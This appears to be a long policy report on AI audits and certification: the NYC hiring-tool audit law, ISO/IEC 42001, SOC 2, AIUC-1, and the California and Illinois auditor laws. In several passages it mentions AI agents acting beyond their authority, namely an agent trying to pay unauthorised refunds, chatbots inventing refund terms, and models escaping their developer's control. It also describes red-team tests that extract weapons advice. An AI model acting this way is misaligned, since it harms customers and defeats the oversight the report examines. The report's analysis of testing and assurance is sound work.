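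The rules also leave much room for manipulation. DCWP normally requires real data from past use of the tool, which can come from several employers, and allows test data only when there is too little real data. But one auditor interviewed for the study said the guidance had almost nothing on how to sample the data, and that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor added that their own firm would not do this. The study shows that cherry-picking is easy but does not measure how often it happens.

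The interviewees disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some audited clients' tools and also advised on how to fix them, while others thought that an auditor who gives advice is no longer independent. A few refused to call themselves auditors for this reason. Two worried that the fee might compromise independence. Some employers had early audits done in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent. This seems to conflict with the rule's ban on employment relationships.

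The law did have some good effects. Several auditors said that it had persuaded companies to document their AI systems and to consider wider questions about how they used them. Some auditing firms made more money from advising companies on these matters than from the audits.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

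DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. On its page about the law, DCWP invites people to report a missing audit, summary or notice, but an applicant who receives no notice may not know that a tool was used. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

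DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Nobody has tested these in court, but such a large difference suggests that DCWP's check was superficial. The department had an enforcement workbook and access to technical experts in another city department, but used neither when deciding whether these companies had broken the rules.

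All 32 companies had already published audits. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP took the companies' names from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The comparison is therefore strong evidence about DCWP's checking, but it provides very little information about employers that published nothing, which are likely to have the more serious breaches.

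Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The text of the law seems to support the Comptroller, because it lets the city bring any action needed to correct a violation, without requiring a complaint. But it contains no specific power to inspect an employer's tools or records, which would make it difficult to challenge an employer that says its tool is exempt.

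DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and tracking, more use of technical experts, and closer checks on the audits, including interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate.

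The agency declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some. This undermines its main defence, because an agency that mostly waits for complaints, and loses many of them, would see little evidence of non-compliance however much there was. Timko and Schmidt still expect enforcement to become more structured, but they work for DCI, a consultancy that sells audits under the law.

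### Changes in 2026

The basic duties were the same in August 2026, when *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) described an annual independent audit, a public summary and a notice to candidates. Cunningham and Witt warned employers not to take the limited enforcement so far as a sign of low risk. The city council has also passed *Local Law 25* (2026), which requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees.

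The bigger change is at DCWP. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. Its new research and analytics division could help with the technical checks that the Comptroller found lacking. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The agency is also pursuing personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so it's unclear how much of the new capacity will go to overseeing hiring tools.

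Connecticut has borrowed from New York City's law but left out the audit. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants and employees about the tools they use and the personal data those tools analyse. Testing for bias will be optional, although courts may take it into account when someone sues for discrimination.

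## Voluntary certificates: ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Most companies that sell AI products choose what evidence to show customers. A buyer may receive an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how an organisation manages AI, or a SOC 2 report, which contains an accountant's opinion on the controls around an information system. A newer certificate, AIUC-1, covers a particular AI agent and includes tests of how it behaves. All three are voluntary, and vendors usually get them because customers ask for them.

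### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation develops, supplies or uses AI. A company that follows it must set objectives for AI, name the people responsible, assess the risks to itself and to the people its systems affect, monitor the results and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The company must justify any control it leaves out.

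A certification body first reads the company's documents to see whether it is ready for a full audit. Its auditors then interview staff and check a sample of records to find out whether the company follows its own procedures. *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (Rieben, 2026) lists transparency, bias, human oversight and data management among the controls the auditors test. The company has to correct any serious failings before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The auditors come back at least once a year.

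Certifiers have their own standards to meet. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of all management systems and bars them from advising a client on the system they certify. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes its purpose as a harmonised approach to technical competence. Such competence matters because an auditor who has spent a career on factory quality systems may not recognise a badly designed model test.

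UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, has finished the pilot that was under way when the government published its 2025 roadmap, and now takes applications through its normal process. In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to UKAS accreditation and 12 more had applied, and UKAS was observing auditors in the UK, the US, China and India. The British Standards Institution (BSI) was the first to qualify, that November, according to BSI (2025). At least two more of the seven, LRQA and ISOQAR, have since been accredited. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March. A company can still buy an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an unaccredited certifier, so a buyer who is shown a certificate should also check that the certifier is accredited.

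Even an accredited certifier doesn't have to measure how well a product works. Take the vendor whose scan-reading software had a claimed sensitivity of 95% but a measured sensitivity of 90%. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that the vendor had a procedure for testing its software, followed it and kept the results. The auditor wouldn't run the software on 200 scans, and the standard contains no minimum sensitivity. A careful auditor might notice that the advertised figure didn't match the records, but only if the audit sample included that product and the relevant record. ISO/IEC 17021-1 reflects this limit by requiring certifiers to stop clients from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging.

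Rieben, a partner at Linford & Company, which audits companies against this standard, sees the focus on management as a strength. A test covers one version of a model, while a management system continues to work as the model changes, and he calls this the only method that can cope with that drift. A single test does soon go out of date, but a customer could ask for it to be repeated every few months. A company can also follow a good procedure and still sell a mediocre product.

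### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report is an attestation, an independent accountant's formal opinion on statements a company has made about itself. The company describes its system and the controls it has chosen, and the accountant examines them against criteria owned by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes the criteria as a framework for assessing controls over information systems. The security criteria always apply, and the company can choose to add those for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The opinion can include reservations and is not a certificate, although people often talk of being "SOC 2 certified".

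SOC 2 has two types of report. For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

Suppose a vendor requires a second engineer to approve every change to its AI agent's instructions. For a Type 1 report, the accountant confirms that the rule exists and makes sense. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might take 25 of the 200 changes from the past six months and look for the approvals. If ten of the 200 changes lacked approval, the sample would have about a 75% chance of including at least one of them. The report would list any missing approvals the accountant found, so customers learn more from reading the test results than from only checking that a report exists.

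SOC 2 became common without any law requiring it. Rieben recalls that around 2010 companies were moving payroll and customer data to cloud providers after little more than a questionnaire. Some large customers then began requiring independent reports, and within a few years a provider without one could hardly win a large contract. He expects AI to follow the same course. He suggests adding AI controls, such as model validation and monitoring for declining performance, to an existing SOC 2 examination, which would cost less than a separate audit. Since the company chooses its controls, a customer would have to read the report to find out whether they include any for AI.

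The history of SOC 2 also warns of a weakness in voluntary certificates. A customer who only needs a report on file has no reason to care how thorough it is, so the vendor can choose the cheapest and quickest auditor. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that audit firms' promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the market to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint competes in the compliance business, so it has an interest in criticising cheaper rivals, but Rieben's account of how demand arose makes the complaint plausible.

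The AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria in October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 for AI agents, which can look up records, send messages or make payments as well as answer questions. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system) in July 2026, reproduces the requirements. The 51 requirements in force cover six areas.

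| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Test whether hostile users can manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Test for harmful answers and for answers outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Test for invented facts and unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Have a plan for when a false answer costs customers money |
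| Society | 2 | Prevent use in cyber attacks or to make weapons |

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months. The rest mostly concern safeguards, policies and records, and some are optional. Zeltser warns that a vendor can satisfy parts of the safety and society areas with documents alone. This seems right for society, where the main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model. But for safety, the July 2026 version requires outside tests of harmful answers, out-of-scope answers and any other serious risks the vendor has identified.

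Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first firm that AIUC authorised to do the audits, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. The vendor decides which agent to put forward.
2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard, and helps it fill the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks and difficult requests.
4. An outside auditor, which the vendor picks from those AIUC has accredited, examines the evidence and writes a report.
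5. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

AIUC then repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns after a year. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor can choose which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. A company with one good agent and four poor ones could therefore hold the certificate by having only the good one audited.

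The published requirements set no pass mark for invented facts. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, which reproduces the rule, says an auditor expects a report with the method, the findings and a timetable for improvements. AIUC may apply a threshold when it reviews the results, but a buyer can't tell from the rule how often a certified agent gives false answers.

The AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification in October 2026 that combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The two fit together fairly well, because a buyer could use an accountant's examination of who can change an agent to judge whether the version AIUC tested is likely to stay the same. Bramwell reports that the partners call the certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.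 Its independence is debatable if AIUC still helps vendors prepare for the tests it runs.

### An agent that invents refund terms

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket to a family funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* lists legal fees, bad press and lost goodwill as other harms to the airline.

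Suppose an online shop buys a customer-service agent from a vendor that holds all three documents. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, but in 0.5% of conversations about refunds, the agent tells the customer that the limit is 60 days. With 20,000 refund conversations a month, 100 customers a month receive a false promise.

| Document | What it could have revealed | What it would probably have missed |
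|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That the vendor had a procedure for testing answers and dealing with complaints | That this agent invents refund terms, and how often |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | That someone changed the agent's instructions without approval, or that logs were missing | False answers from an agent whose every change had approval |
| AIUC-1 certificate and test report | That the agent invented facts under test, or could pay refunds without a limit | Errors about this shop's terms, if the tests used a different set-up |

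AIUC-1 comes closest because someone questions the agent. Whether the tests find the fault depends first on how many of them concern refunds. CFO Dive reports that the accountancy firm KPMG put one of its own agents through AIUC-1, with more than 900 tests covering invented facts, content safety, hostile instructions and other risks. If 100 of 900 tests concerned refunds, an agent with an error rate of 0.5% would have about a 61% chance of passing all 100. With 500 refund tests, the chance of passing them all would fall to about 8%.

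The testers also need to know the shop's terms. If they tested the vendor's standard version with a made-up returns policy, they could find out whether the agent tends to stick to the policy it has, but not whether it misreads an awkward paragraph in this shop's policy. AIUC makes a similar point to the Financial Stability Board: a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured and controlled the system properly for its own use. And if the vendor replaced the underlying model a week after the quarterly test, the agent could make false promises to almost 300 customers before anybody tested it again.

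False promises and unauthorised payments need different safeguards. AIUC gives the example of an agent that tries to pay an unauthorised refund. The standard calls for limits on the tools an agent can use and the sums it can spend, records of what it does, and outside tests that try to make it exceed its authority. These measures could stop the agent from sending money on day 45, but the customer would still have the promise in writing, as Air Canada's customer did.

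The shop could ask the vendor to run about 600 varied refund conversations using the shop's real terms. If all the answers were correct, the shop could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 0.5%, provided real customers ask similar questions. For this fault, the result would be more useful than any of the three documents. But the shop would still need the other evidence for risks it can't easily test, such as whether the vendor's staff can read messages from the shop's customers.

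### Insurance as a source of demand

Insurers might make AI certificates spread faster than customers would by themselves. In the refund example, the shop's expected loss is simple to calculate if each false promise costs £40:

expected monthly loss = conversations × error rate × cost per error = 20,000 × 0.5% × £40 = £4,000

An insurer can get the first and last of these numbers from the shop's accounts. It would normally estimate the error rate from past claims, but claims about last year's model may have little to do with this year's. An episode of the podcast Security & GRC Decoded with an AIUC founder covers this problem, and according to the episode, many insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their cyber policies. A company that loses its cover has a reason to buy a certificate if that gets it a new policy.

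The voice-software company ElevenLabs obtained such a policy in February 2026. AiNews describes it as the first to cover AI voice agents and says the company qualified through AIUC-1 certification, which included more than 5,000 adversarial simulations. Adversarial simulations measure how well an agent performs when someone tries to make it fail. To price ordinary mistakes, an insurer also needs to know how often the agent fails on routine requests, such as refunds.

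AIUC's founders appeal to the history of insurance. In an interview with Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist pointed to safety tests of electrical appliances and cars, and said that independent bodies, not Toyota, do the crash tests. The comparison makes AIUC-1 look better than it should. Insurers fund the best-known private crash-test body in the US, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes poor ratings as well as good ones. But AIUC's clients are the companies whose agents it tests, and a vendor that fails can keep the result private.

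### Who gains from a pass

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that insurance makes them careful, because AIUC would directly bear the losses from badly tested agents.

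The founders' argument depends on who pays the claims, so a buyer who finds it persuasive has reason to ask. If AIUC pays them, it loses money directly when it issues bad certificates. If another insurer pays and AIUC only earns a commission, AIUC might still lose its reputation and its insurance partner over bad certificates, but the insurer would lose most of the money and so have the stronger reason to insist on strict tests.

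AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could cause "correlated false confidence", where many institutions are wrong about the same thing at once. AIUC-1 would pose this danger itself if it became as common as SOC 2.

The auditors have commercial interests too. BSI offers AIUC-1 audits in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* and advertises its three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 on the same page. Schellman audits for both certificates and recommends that organisations combine them, though it says it acts only as an assessor and doesn't upsell. LRQA expects to earn £200 million from AI, digital assurance and cybersecurity services by 2030, at least a fifth of its revenue, according to FM Business Daily's *LRQA expands digital trust capabilities with ISO 42001 certification*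 (2025). Accountants sell SOC 2 reports, and their professional body, the AICPA, writes the criteria.

Their technical arguments can still be right. Sensiba, another AIUC-1 auditor, says that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work or how badly the agent fails when they don't. The claim helps Sensiba sell AIUC-1, but it follows from what the ISO standard covers.

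### Uptake and competing marks

Speed is a large part of the case for private certificates. Companies held AIUC-1 certificates within a year of its launch, and AIUC revises the standard quarterly. The official routes have taken longer. Almost two years passed between the publication of ISO/IEC 42001 and the first UKAS accreditation, and the EU's harmonised standards for AI are still late. But AIUC can move fast partly because it can change the rules without anyone else's agreement, and the frequent revisions mean that a buyer comparing two certificates has to check which version each vendor met.

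Vendors can also reuse the results of one audit to answer the same questions from hundreds of customers, most of whom couldn't do the work themselves. Rieben describes a mid-sized organisation that believed it used no AI but had bought three AI systems, for recruitment, billing disputes and credit scoring. Its only evidence about them was a vendor's questionnaire and a contract. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate would have been better evidence.

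Companies with AIUC-1 certificates include KPMG and the AI coding companies Cursor and Lovable. In November 2026 BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to get one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that keeps a public register of cloud providers, now lets them add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries. This is a weaker endorsement than it looks because, according to KPMG, the Alliance helped develop AIUC-1.

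These announcements are evidence that vendors want the certificate, but they don't include figures on whether certified agents make fewer mistakes than others. KPMG said the tests of its agent identified no critical or major vulnerabilities, so a buyer doesn't know how many lesser ones there were or how AIUC defined "major". Even a comparison of failure rates would be hard to interpret, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek certification. Insurers could eventually provide better evidence if they recorded each covered agent's test results and compared them with later claims.

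The number of marks is growing. ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* announced an ethical AI certification for media and advertising companies ten days after the AICPA and AIUC announced theirs. A vendor can choose the cheapest or easiest mark to get, and many customers won't know the difference between a certificate for the vendor's management and one for its product.

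## Independent AI auditors in US state and federal policy

Anyone in the US can currently set up as an AI auditor, and before 2026 no state required the largest AI developers to hire one. California and Illinois have each addressed one of these gaps. California's governor signed two laws on who may act as an auditor, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an annual audit by an auditor they choose. A draft bill in Congress would combine the two states' approaches, and six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors voluntarily.

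### California's register of auditors

From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. AB 1405 defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. For example, California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to write a safety framework and follow it. A firm that checked a developer's controls for meeting those requirements would need to register. The rule probably wouldn't apply to a laboratory that measured how many cases the scan-reading software finds, or to a firm that audited agents for a voluntary certificate such as AIUC-1.

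Registering as an AI auditor in California is easy. Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must provide its contact details, its certificates or accreditations, the California laws it audits against, a description of its procedures and the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. It pays an annual fee but takes no examination and needs no minimum experience, and the agency has to state that registration is not an endorsement. A company can use the register to compare auditors' methods, but a registration number is poor evidence of skill. Unlike the voluntary register that the UK is considering, California's is mandatory, but its entry requirements are looser.

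The rules are more demanding once an auditor has registered:

- It may not audit a company if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the client.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.
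- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
- It must keep its reports and supporting evidence for at least ten years.

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from working for a client in the 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, auditors can apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, so an auditor who wants one still has a reason to be lenient.

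Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must set out the scope and results, suggest remedies where appropriate and state whether the client followed its own safety protocols. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important evidence or access the auditor lacked. This would make it harder to pass off a superficial audit as a thorough one to anyone who sees the report. The auditor must give the report to the client, but neither of them has to publish it.

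Licensed accountants are exempt from the detailed rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's own standards, including those of the AICPA. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates.

Under AB 1405, anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removal, the auditor gets a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 sets no fines and no specific penalty for selling audits without registering, though California's general law against unlawful business practices may apply to unregistered sellers.

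### Designated verifiers

SB 813 adds a second, voluntary status for AI auditors, called independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is an auditor that the state has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Universities and non-profits can apply, as well as companies.

The chaptered text, meaning the version that became law, appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation and develop procedures for suspending or ending it. An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency has to consider at least whether the applicant:

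- can assess the risks of a system in operation
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- manages conflicts of interest
- is free of operational or management dependence on the companies it assesses.

An IVO can accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. It must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding that affect its independence. It can lose its designation for misrepresentations in its audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity, among other things.

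No company has to hire an IVO or have a covered audit before it develops, sells or operates AI in California. The agency must state that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system. The law doesn't create a certificate or mark for products, or list what an IVO must check.

Several published descriptions of the law make it sound stronger than it is. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still describes a standards commission that legislators removed in August. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a California Senate news item on the website of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, says that by January 2028 the state must certify organisations that can test frontier models before release. The enacted text sets that deadline for criteria and procedures, gives no date for the first designation, and doesn't mention testing before release.

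### How SB 813 lost its certificates and its standards

SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show three main designs.

| Version | Who would set the requirements | What the outside body would do | What the developer would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Private bodies, under plans they submitted to the attorney general | Certify AI models and applications, and withdraw certificates | A legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care |
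| June 2026 | A state commission | Assess systems against the commission's standards | A way to show that it exceeded the legal minimum |
| Enacted | Each IVO proposes its own methods, and the state agency sets criteria for IVOs | Assess risks, if a company hires it | An audit that a court may take into account |

In the 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for three-year terms. Each would have had to present a plan for keeping risks acceptable, including risks from cyber attacks, weapons and AI systems that act on their own. If a certified product injured someone and the victim sued, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim's evidence showed otherwise.

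The presumption was meant to create demand for certification. Developers would have paid for it to reduce their legal risk, much as a company might buy AIUC-1 certification to get insurance. But the presumption would also have made lenient certifiers valuable, because an undeserved certificate would have protected a developer as well as an earned one. The harm would have fallen on injured people who had no say in the choice of certifier.

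By June 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption and instead proposed a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, the commission would have published two tiers of standards. The minimum tier would have covered compliance with state law, and the advanced tier systems that substantially exceeded it. The advanced criteria included a system's efficacy and reliability as well as its safety and security. They were the closest the bill came to addressing whether a product works well enough for its purpose.

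Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both standards. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version 31–7, approved the Assembly's changes 37–0 six days later. The original legal protection was reduced to one sentence, which makes an audit performed under a standard identified through the law relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This is far weaker than a presumption, because the court can decide how much weight to give the audit.

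### Fathom, the Chamber and the software industry

Fathom, a US non-profit, was the sponsor of SB 813, meaning the outside group that promoted it. Fathom argues that legislatures can't write technical rules as quickly as AI changes. It wants governments to decide which outcomes matter and leave the tests to independent private verifiers, which it says would have an incentive to find better tests. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, made much the same argument in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, pointed out that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI.

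Both letters concerned the version with a commission. The Alliance particularly liked that the commission would set the standards and auditors would apply them. Under the enacted law, the state will choose the verifiers but won't decide which outcomes they should verify, so the law isn't really the model that these supporters described.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, doubted that the commission's seven members could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies draw on thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber also objected that the bill left unclear whether the standards would be advisory or binding, and whether the commission had to consult the public before adopting them. TechNet, a trade association, warned of a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio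 was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut a pilot programme. Removing the commission answered most of the Chamber's objections.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the August amendments but still opposed the bill. It said California should decide which uses of AI need independent verification before regulating the organisations that might provide it. It also objected that applicants don't need a record of similar work, accreditation under a recognised scheme, or outside validation of their methods, even though customers and courts may take the state's designation as proof of quality.

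Based on the law's text alone, the criticism of the entry requirements is convincing. The EU's AI Act sets fairly detailed requirements for notified bodies, while California's agency only has to "consider" whether an IVO is competent. But the agency has until 2028 to write the criteria. It must look at existing standards, and it could require accreditation or a track record. The quality of the scheme will therefore depend largely on decisions that officials haven't yet made. Officials must first hear from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so these engineers will be advising on the auditors who may later assess them.

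The argument about timing is weaker. The Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups had opposed AB 1405 partly because AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards, professional discipline and resources. The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 because no law yet required the audits. Legislators who accepted both arguments could never start, because they would need auditors before requiring audits and an audit requirement before regulating auditors. The Alliance prefers that companies run their own risk programmes and impact assessments. These first-party checks are useful, but the bill's supporters wanted something more independent.

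The Alliance also feared that companies would buy audits just to protect themselves in court. It asked for a guarantee that the lack of an audit couldn't by itself establish negligence. The final law provides only that failing to follow one of its standards doesn't create liability on its own. A careful company may therefore feel some pressure to hire an IVO, though probably not much until courts show how they treat such audits.

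Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, told MLex (2026) that the California laws are the first step towards auditing requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". An earlier draft of California's 2025 law on advanced AI required an annual independent audit, but the final version did not.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted an annual audit requirement much like the one California dropped. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describes Illinois as the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

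Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, counting their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The Act does not cover an unreliable hiring tool or scan reader.

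From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces these risks, and must comply with it. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that first qualifies later has 90 days before the duty starts. The audit then works as follows:

1. The developer chooses an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
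2. The developer gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking.
3. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, with any material deviations, recommendations and a detailed assessment of internal controls. It must also describe its methods, the information it saw and any conflicts of interest.
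4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. The attorney general has an express right only to a redacted copy. This is odd because the attorney general enforces the Act, though the public-records exemption for unredacted reports suggests that legislators expected the state to hold some. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or afterwards.

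A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A critical report may worry developers more than the penalty, because customers, investors and journalists will be able to read it. A bad report doesn't by itself stop the developer from selling its model, whereas the refusal of an EU certificate would.

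The three state laws treat independence and disclosure quite differently.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | Illinois |
| Who has to act | The state agency, and auditors that want to be IVOs | Anyone selling covered AI audits | Large frontier developers |
| Main date | 1 January 2028, for the criteria | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028, for the first audits |
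| Fees | Market rate, regardless of the result | Reasonable | Regardless of the result |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific ban | Banned | No specific ban |
| Reporting | IVO's annual report on its methods, to the agency and legislature | Audit report to the client | Redacted audit report to the public |
| Sanction | Loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the developer |

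Illinois leaves the auditor's qualifications fairly open. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. A consultancy could perhaps help a developer write its framework and then audit compliance with it, since the rule against a financial interest doesn't clearly cover earlier paid advice. AB 1405 bans this kind of self-review, but its definition of a covered audit presumably refers to California law, so the ban probably wouldn't apply to an auditor who checked a developer only against the Illinois Act.

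### Auditing the developer and testing the model

Audits in both states examine a developer's controls, meaning what it promised to do, what procedures it has and whether its staff follow them. Testing the model is a different check and can produce the opposite result.

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it won't release a model if expert testers can get dangerous weapons advice from it in more than 1% of attempts. Its staff make 300 attempts on a new model and succeed twice, a rate of about 0.7%, so an executive approves the release. An auditor looks for the test plan, the results and the approval, and finds them in order, so the developer has followed its framework.

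A good auditor would also notice that the test was small. A model with a true rate of 1.5% would do this well about 17% of the time. But if the framework didn't specify the number of attempts, the developer hasn't deviated from it, and the auditor can do little more than recommend a larger test.

Suppose a more skilled outside team attacks the same model and succeeds in 12 of 300 attempts, or 4%. The model exceeds the developer's own limit of 1%, although the audit was honest and found no breach. But the outside team would not learn whether executives ignore bad results or whether anyone will test the next model properly. Neither the audit nor the test would show whether 1% was a sensible limit.

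The Illinois audit covers a little more than procedures, because the Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check compliance with that ban, an auditor has to consider whether the developer's safety claims are true. If the developer in the example advertised that its model "cannot" give weapons advice, its own two successful attempts to get such advice would contradict the claim. Claims about speed, accuracy or usefulness would normally be outside the audit, even if they were false.

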